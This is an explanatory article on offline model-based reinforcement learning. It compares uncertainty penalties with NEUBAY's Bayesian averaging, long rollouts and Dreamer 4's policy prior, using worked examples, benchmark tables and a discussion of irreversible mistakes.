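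### Errors that the benchmarks leave out

D4RL's recorded rewards come from the simulator's own formulas, and the rewards in the relabelled tasks were also recomputed by formula, so the labels in all these tests are correct and nothing like Mislabelled can occur. Unlabelled can occur only in a mild form, because a network can usually learn such simple formulas wherever it can predict the motion. Leaving out a penalty on reward-head disagreement therefore barely hurts a method's performance on these tasks.

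The benchmarks contain errors like Gap and Edge, but each score combines their effects. If Sims and colleagues are right that dynamics penalties help partly by accident, then these penalties score differently on D4RL partly because some happen to protect the value head better than others.

### The five actions under every penalty

The example treats each type of error separately. The table uses the same settings as before: a penalty of 5 times the dynamics disagreement, a penalty of 3 times the reward-head disagreement, and a reduction of the next state's value by twice the critics' spread. The last column applies all three.

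| Action | True Q | No penalty | Reward charge (MOPO's form) | HALT (MOReL) | Imagined data (COMBO, one backup) | Adversary (RAMBO's game) | Lowest critic (RAVL) | Reward-head charge | All disagreement penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gap | 1 | 19 | 4 | −89 | 9.5 | −10 | 19 | 19 | 4 |
| Unlabelled | 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 5.5 | −10 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
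| Mislabelled | 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 21 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Edge | 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 34 | 28 | 4.6 | 28 | 4.6 |
| **Chosen action** | Road | Edge | Edge | Edge | Edge | Edge | Gap | Edge | Mislabelled |
| **True value of choice** | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 3 |

No single penalty gets the agent onto Road, and five leave it on Edge. Only the lowest-critic rule corrects Edge, but the agent then jumps, which is the worst result in the table.

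With all the disagreement penalties together, the agent picks Mislabelled, which is worth 3, over Road, which is worth 10. It does worse than with no penalty, although three of its four false estimates are now close to the truth. The penalties can't detect the fourth error, in the estimate for Mislabelled, and they have lowered every estimate that competed with it. Larger coefficients would not help. Replacing the dynamics penalty with HALT would lower the estimate for Gap further but still leave the estimate for Mislabelled at 15.

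Smaller coefficients would make the results worse in another way. With a coefficient of 1 for each penalty, Edge would score 16.3, Gap 16, Mislabelled 15 and Unlabelled 11, so all four bad actions would still rank above Road.

If the labels are correct, as they are in D4RL, Mislabelled falls to its true value of 3 and the agent in the last column takes Road. It would get a perfect score on such a benchmark, but the score would not show what the agent does when the labels are wrong.

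## Can an agent do without a penalty?

Penalties lower the estimated value of unfamiliar behaviour before the agent has tried it. If the jump across Gap would succeed, a penalized agent may never find out. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* argues that an agent can often do without a penalty. Its method, NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), maximizes the average return over many plausible models and relies on the agent to adjust once it sees how the real environment behaves.

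### Averaging over plausible models

RAMBO's game judges a policy by the worst model that fits the data. NEUBAY judges it by the average,

$$\max_\pi\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}V^{\pi}_{\hat T_i},$$

over an ensemble of 100 networks that each predict the next state and the reward. In Bayesian terms, the ensemble approximates the posterior, which says how plausible each possible environment is given the dataset. With the same five predicted landings for Gap as before (40, 40, 20, 0 and 0), the average is 19 and the worst case 1.

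NEUBAY and MBPO without a penalty both train on an ensemble. NEUBAY keeps the same network throughout each rollout, whereas MBPO picks a new one at every step. NEUBAY's policy also takes the whole history of states, actions and rewards as input, so it can infer from early results which network is generating the rollout and act accordingly. In the real environment, the same policy infers the dynamics from its history in the same way, without further training.

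Such an agent treats an unseen action as uncertain rather than inherently good or bad. According to *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent explores when it expects to gain more from resolving the uncertainty than it expects to lose by taking the action.

### A bandit with one unrecorded arm

The simplest case for averaging is a two-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The dataset holds 1,000 pulls of arm A, which gives a reward of 1 half the time, and none of arm B. The trained reward models' predictions differ about ten times as much for B as for A.

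An agent that subtracts a multiple of this disagreement from each reward will always pull A if the coefficient is large enough, whatever B's true reward is. The Bayesian agent trains on some models in which B is better and some in which B is worse, so it learns to try B briefly and then commit to one arm.

To see what the agent can gain or lose this way, suppose it pulls B ten times, stays with B if it pays more than five times, and otherwise switches to A. NEUBAY learns its own rule, which may differ. The table gives the expected winnings over 100 pulls, including cases where the agent chooses wrongly after the first ten.

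| Chance that B pays | Always pull A | Try B first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45.1 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 47.1 |
| 0.55 | 50 | 52.8 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 67.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99.0 |

An agent that tries B can lose at most 5 and gain up to 50. The paper tested its agents at the same five probabilities. The Bayesian agent did slightly worse than a heavily penalized one when B was the worse arm, and clearly better when B was the better arm.

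The paper also proves a guarantee for the average-case policy. Uehara and Sun's worst-case guarantee uses the largest coverage ratio over all candidate models, so a single model that fits the data perfectly but errs elsewhere can make the ratio infinite. The Bayesian version averages the errors over the models before taking the ratio, so one unlikely model can't make it infinite. However, the Bayesian version requires the data to cover both the policy that the agent learns and the best policy.

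This guarantee is also loose. With rewards between −1 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$, 100 candidate models and 95 percent confidence, it requires more than 1.2 million transitions to rule out even the largest possible shortfall, assuming a coverage ratio of 1. The guarantee also assumes that one of the candidates is the true environment. The proof that averaging can beat worst-case training relies on a single constructed bandit, so it doesn't show how often averaging does better.

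### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

Without a penalty, the agent needs another defence against overestimated values. NEUBAY uses long rollouts. Backups along a rollout of $H$ steps combine into

$$Q(s_0,a_0)\approx\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_j+\gamma^H\hat Q(s_H,a_H).$$

The last term is the risky one because $s_H$ may be an edge-of-reach state, whose value is never trained. At $\gamma=0.99$, its weight is 0.951 for $H=5$ and 0.076 for $H=256$. If the critic overestimates the last state's value by 100, the first estimate is about 95 too high after a five-step rollout and 7.6 too high after 256 steps.

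Longer rollouts also collect more small errors. Let $\delta_j$ be the error left by each backup and $\epsilon$ the error at the last state. The paper bounds the total error by

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\delta_j+\gamma^H\epsilon.$$

With $\delta_j=0.1$ and $\epsilon=100$, the bound is 95.6 at five steps and 16.9 at 256. It covers only the gap between the estimate and the policy's value inside the model, so any error in the predicted states and rewards is additional.

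In the five-action example, long rollouts could correct the value of Edge. If the rollout continues for 16 accurate steps past Edge's next state, and the critic overrates the new last state by the same 25, Edge's value at $\gamma=0.9$ falls from 28 to 9.7, just below Road's 10. Long rollouts don't correct the value of Gap, because the model predicts the wrong landing there.

### Where to cut a rollout

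Imagining hundreds of steps works only if the model's errors stay under control. NEUBAY's networks use layer normalization, which rescales the internal signals and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. Without it, the largest prediction errors grew explosively in 16 of 18 tests. The limit prevents extreme predictions, but predictions within it can still be wrong.

NEUBAY uses uncertainty to end rollouts, stopping each one when the ensemble disagrees more than it does on any recorded state-action pair. The same threshold worked best in MOReL's test on Hopper. But NEUBAY truncates the rollout and keeps the critic's estimate, so stopping doesn't lower Gap's value as MOReL's HALT does.

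The rule for ending rollouts has a large effect on scores:

| Rule for ending a rollout | Average score on 12 D4RL datasets |
|---|---|
| Disagreement above the highest in the data | 80.1 |
| Above the 99.9th percentile | 69.6 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 45.1 |
| Above the 90th percentile | 22.5 |
| Fixed length, 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Fixed length, 10 steps | 24.8 |
| Fixed length, 3 steps | 14.8 |

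A threshold at the 90th percentile flags one recorded step in ten, so a rollout through similar states lasts about ten steps. This threshold's score is close to the fixed ten-step rule's. With short rollouts, the critic's values rose far above the returns the agent achieved. Under the standard rule, the upper quartile of rollout lengths was between 64 and 512 steps in 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes.

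It is less clear whether the agent needs to measure uncertainty during every rollout, or only to find a suitable length. Zymla and colleagues used ensemble disagreement to cut rollouts short while training a dynamics model, which took 72 percent fewer rollout steps than a fixed length of 32. When they replayed the recorded sequence of rollout lengths without checking uncertainty, the model was just as accurate. The gap between NEUBAY's adaptive rule and its fixed length of 256 steps suggests that checking each state helps more when training a policy, though nobody replayed NEUBAY's rollout lengths to test this.

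NEUBAY is also somewhat pessimistic. It trains ten critics and uses the lower estimate from two chosen at random in each target, a mild form of RAVL's rule. The paper treats this as a general remedy for overestimation rather than as explicit conservatism. With ordinary soft actor-critic, which also uses two critics per target, the average fell to 70.3 with long rollouts and 23.6 with short ones. Rollout length matters more than the choice between these two algorithms, but the comparison doesn't include an agent with a single critic.

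### Results on 33 datasets

The paper tests NEUBAY on four groups of tasks: the D4RL robots, the NeoRL robots, AntMaze, and Adroit, where a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen, a door or a hammer.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
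| AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

A pessimistic method has a higher average than NEUBAY in every group, but NEUBAY does better on some kinds of data than on others. It is among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with middling behaviour and moderately broad coverage, and only 3 of 15 with middling behaviour and narrow coverage. This fits the bandit, where trying something new helps most if the recorded behaviour is poor.

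The paper reports record averages on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. On Walker2d medium, for example, NEUBAY averaged 106.4, against 95.5 for the best earlier method. On one of the Adroit pen datasets, its average of 91.3 is a record only among model-based methods, since the model-free method ReBRAC scored 102.8.

NEUBAY fails most clearly on narrow data. On Hopper medium, it scored 54.2, while several pessimistic methods scored above 100. In the two large AntMaze mazes, it scored 0 and 0.5, while LEQ scored about 60 in both. The paper attributes the maze failures to limited exploration and the difficulty of modelling contact with walls over long distances.

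A useful test adds a penalty to NEUBAY's imagined rewards and changes nothing else. The penalty is a coefficient times the ensemble's disagreement, divided by the average disagreement on the dataset.

| Coefficient | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | AntMaze (4 mazes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

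On D4RL, a small penalty makes no difference on average, but it has large effects on some datasets. A coefficient of 0.2 raises the score on Hopper medium from 54.2 to 105.8, and 0.04 raises Hopper random from 24.5 to 48.2. Choosing the best coefficient for each dataset would raise the D4RL average from 80.1 to 86.8, above VIPO's. Nearly all of that gain comes from these two datasets, and picking the best of five noisy scores exaggerates it. But the paper tuned NEUBAY's other settings without a penalty, which puts the penalized versions at a disadvantage.

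Memory matters less than one would expect from the Bayesian argument. When the policy received only the current state, the D4RL average fell to 75.8, but this was because of one dataset, Hopper medium-replay. The average over the other datasets rose. On NeoRL, the agent without memory did slightly better. In AntMaze, by contrast, the average fell from 43.2 to 1.3. On most of the robot tasks, therefore, NEUBAY's success seems to come from long rollouts rather than from adapting during the test.

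An agent can also combine long rollouts with a penalty. The paper describes a concurrent method, ADM-v2, that simulates whole episodes and applies an uncertainty penalty. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong.

### A policy prior in place of a penalty

A designer can also discourage unfamiliar behaviour without estimating uncertainty, by keeping the policy close to what people did in the data. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, do this with Dreamer 4, an agent that learns the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It never plays the real game during training, which has three phases:

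1. A world model with 2 billion parameters learns to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. A policy head learns to imitate the players, and a reward head learns to predict whether the player has completed one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log.
3. The policy practises inside the world model. The reward head scores each imagined step, and a new value head estimates the reward still to come.

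Before the third phase, the agent makes a frozen copy of the imitating policy, called the prior. Let $D^+$ contain the imagined steps that turned out at least as well as the value head expected, and $D^-$ the rest. The policy then minimizes

$$-\frac{\alpha}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\log\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\alpha}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\log\pi(a\mid s)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{s}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}\big),$$

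where $N$ is the number of imagined steps, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$. The first two terms make good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. The third penalizes the policy for departing from the prior.

If a policy always takes an action to which the prior gives probability $p$, the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$. If the prior matches the data frequencies in the COMBO example, the divergence is 4.6 for Gap and Unlabelled, 1.6 for Mislabelled and Edge, and 0.5 for Road. Like COMBO, the prior therefore discourages rare actions, good or bad, whatever the source of the error. It protects much less against a false reward for common behaviour or an inflated value reached through common actions.

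The loss depends only on whether a step went better or worse than expected, not on how much better or worse. An action overrated by 25 is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one overrated by 1, so a huge value error can't simply outweigh the prior. The policy can still drift, because the prior limits each action separately. Many slightly unusual actions can lead to a situation that appears in no player's recordings, where the prior's predictions are guesses.

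Dreamer 4 has another safeguard against optimism. Half of its training sequences show players completing a task, which helps the policy and reward heads. The dynamics model trains only on the other half, drawn from the whole dataset, because training on successes would make it predict success too often.

Hafner and colleagues tested the agents in 1,000 episodes of one hour each, starting each episode in a random world with no items. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond. The table shows how often each agent obtained three items.

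| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, trained from scratch | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Imitation, starting from Dreamer 4's world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in the world model | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds from offline data alone. The last two rows isolate the effect of practising in imagination, which helps most on the harder items. In successful episodes, this practice also cut the average time to an iron pickaxe from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Much of the improvement over plain imitation comes from the world model's representations and appears before any practice in imagination.

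Hafner and colleagues didn't test the agent without the prior, so we don't know how much the prior contributed. The world model does have errors that an agent could exploit. People who tried 16 tasks inside it could complete 14, but its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change. The results show that an agent can learn a long task in a large world model without an ensemble, but not that it can do so without pessimism, because the prior is itself a penalty on the policy.

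### When a mistake can't be undone

The bandit is an easy case for exploration because a bad pull loses at most one unit of reward and the agent can switch arms immediately. In many offline problems, a mistake may be serious or permanent. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), which also treats offline learning as acting in an environment that the data leave uncertain, warns that failing to manage this uncertainty can be catastrophic.

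Gap shows how averaging can accept such a risk knowingly. Suppose the agent chooses between Road and Gap 100 times, and a fall destroys the robot. The five models value a jump at 37, 37, 19, 1 and 1, and the last two predict a fall. Always taking Road earns 1,000. If one of the first three models is right, jumping every time earns 3,100 on average. Otherwise the robot earns 1 and is lost. The average over all five is

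$$0.6\times3{,}100+0.4\times1=1{,}860.4,$$

so the Bayesian agent jumps, although by its own estimate it has a 40 percent chance of destroying the robot. In the example the jump really does fail, so the robot earns 1 instead of 1,000. The calculation is correct for an agent that cares only about average return. An agent that maximizes its worst case would take Road.

Averaging also misses dangers that no network predicts. Even if the robot survived an unexpected fall, its policy would never have trained in a world where jumps fail, so there is little reason to expect it to adapt well.

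Adapting to a false reward is even harder. NEUBAY's policy receives rewards as part of its history, so someone has to measure them after deployment. At Mislabelled, the sensor or rater that produced the false 6 in the dataset might produce it again. If the policy received the true −6 instead, that reward would contradict every model it trained on.

The paper itself recommends bringing back uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. The benchmarks understate this need because a simulated robot that falls starts again in the next episode. Average scores also don't show how much training runs differ. On Walker2d medium, NEUBAY has a record average of 106.4, with a standard deviation of 23.0 over six runs, while VIPO averages 93.1 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Someone who can deploy only one trained policy might reasonably prefer VIPO despite its lower average.
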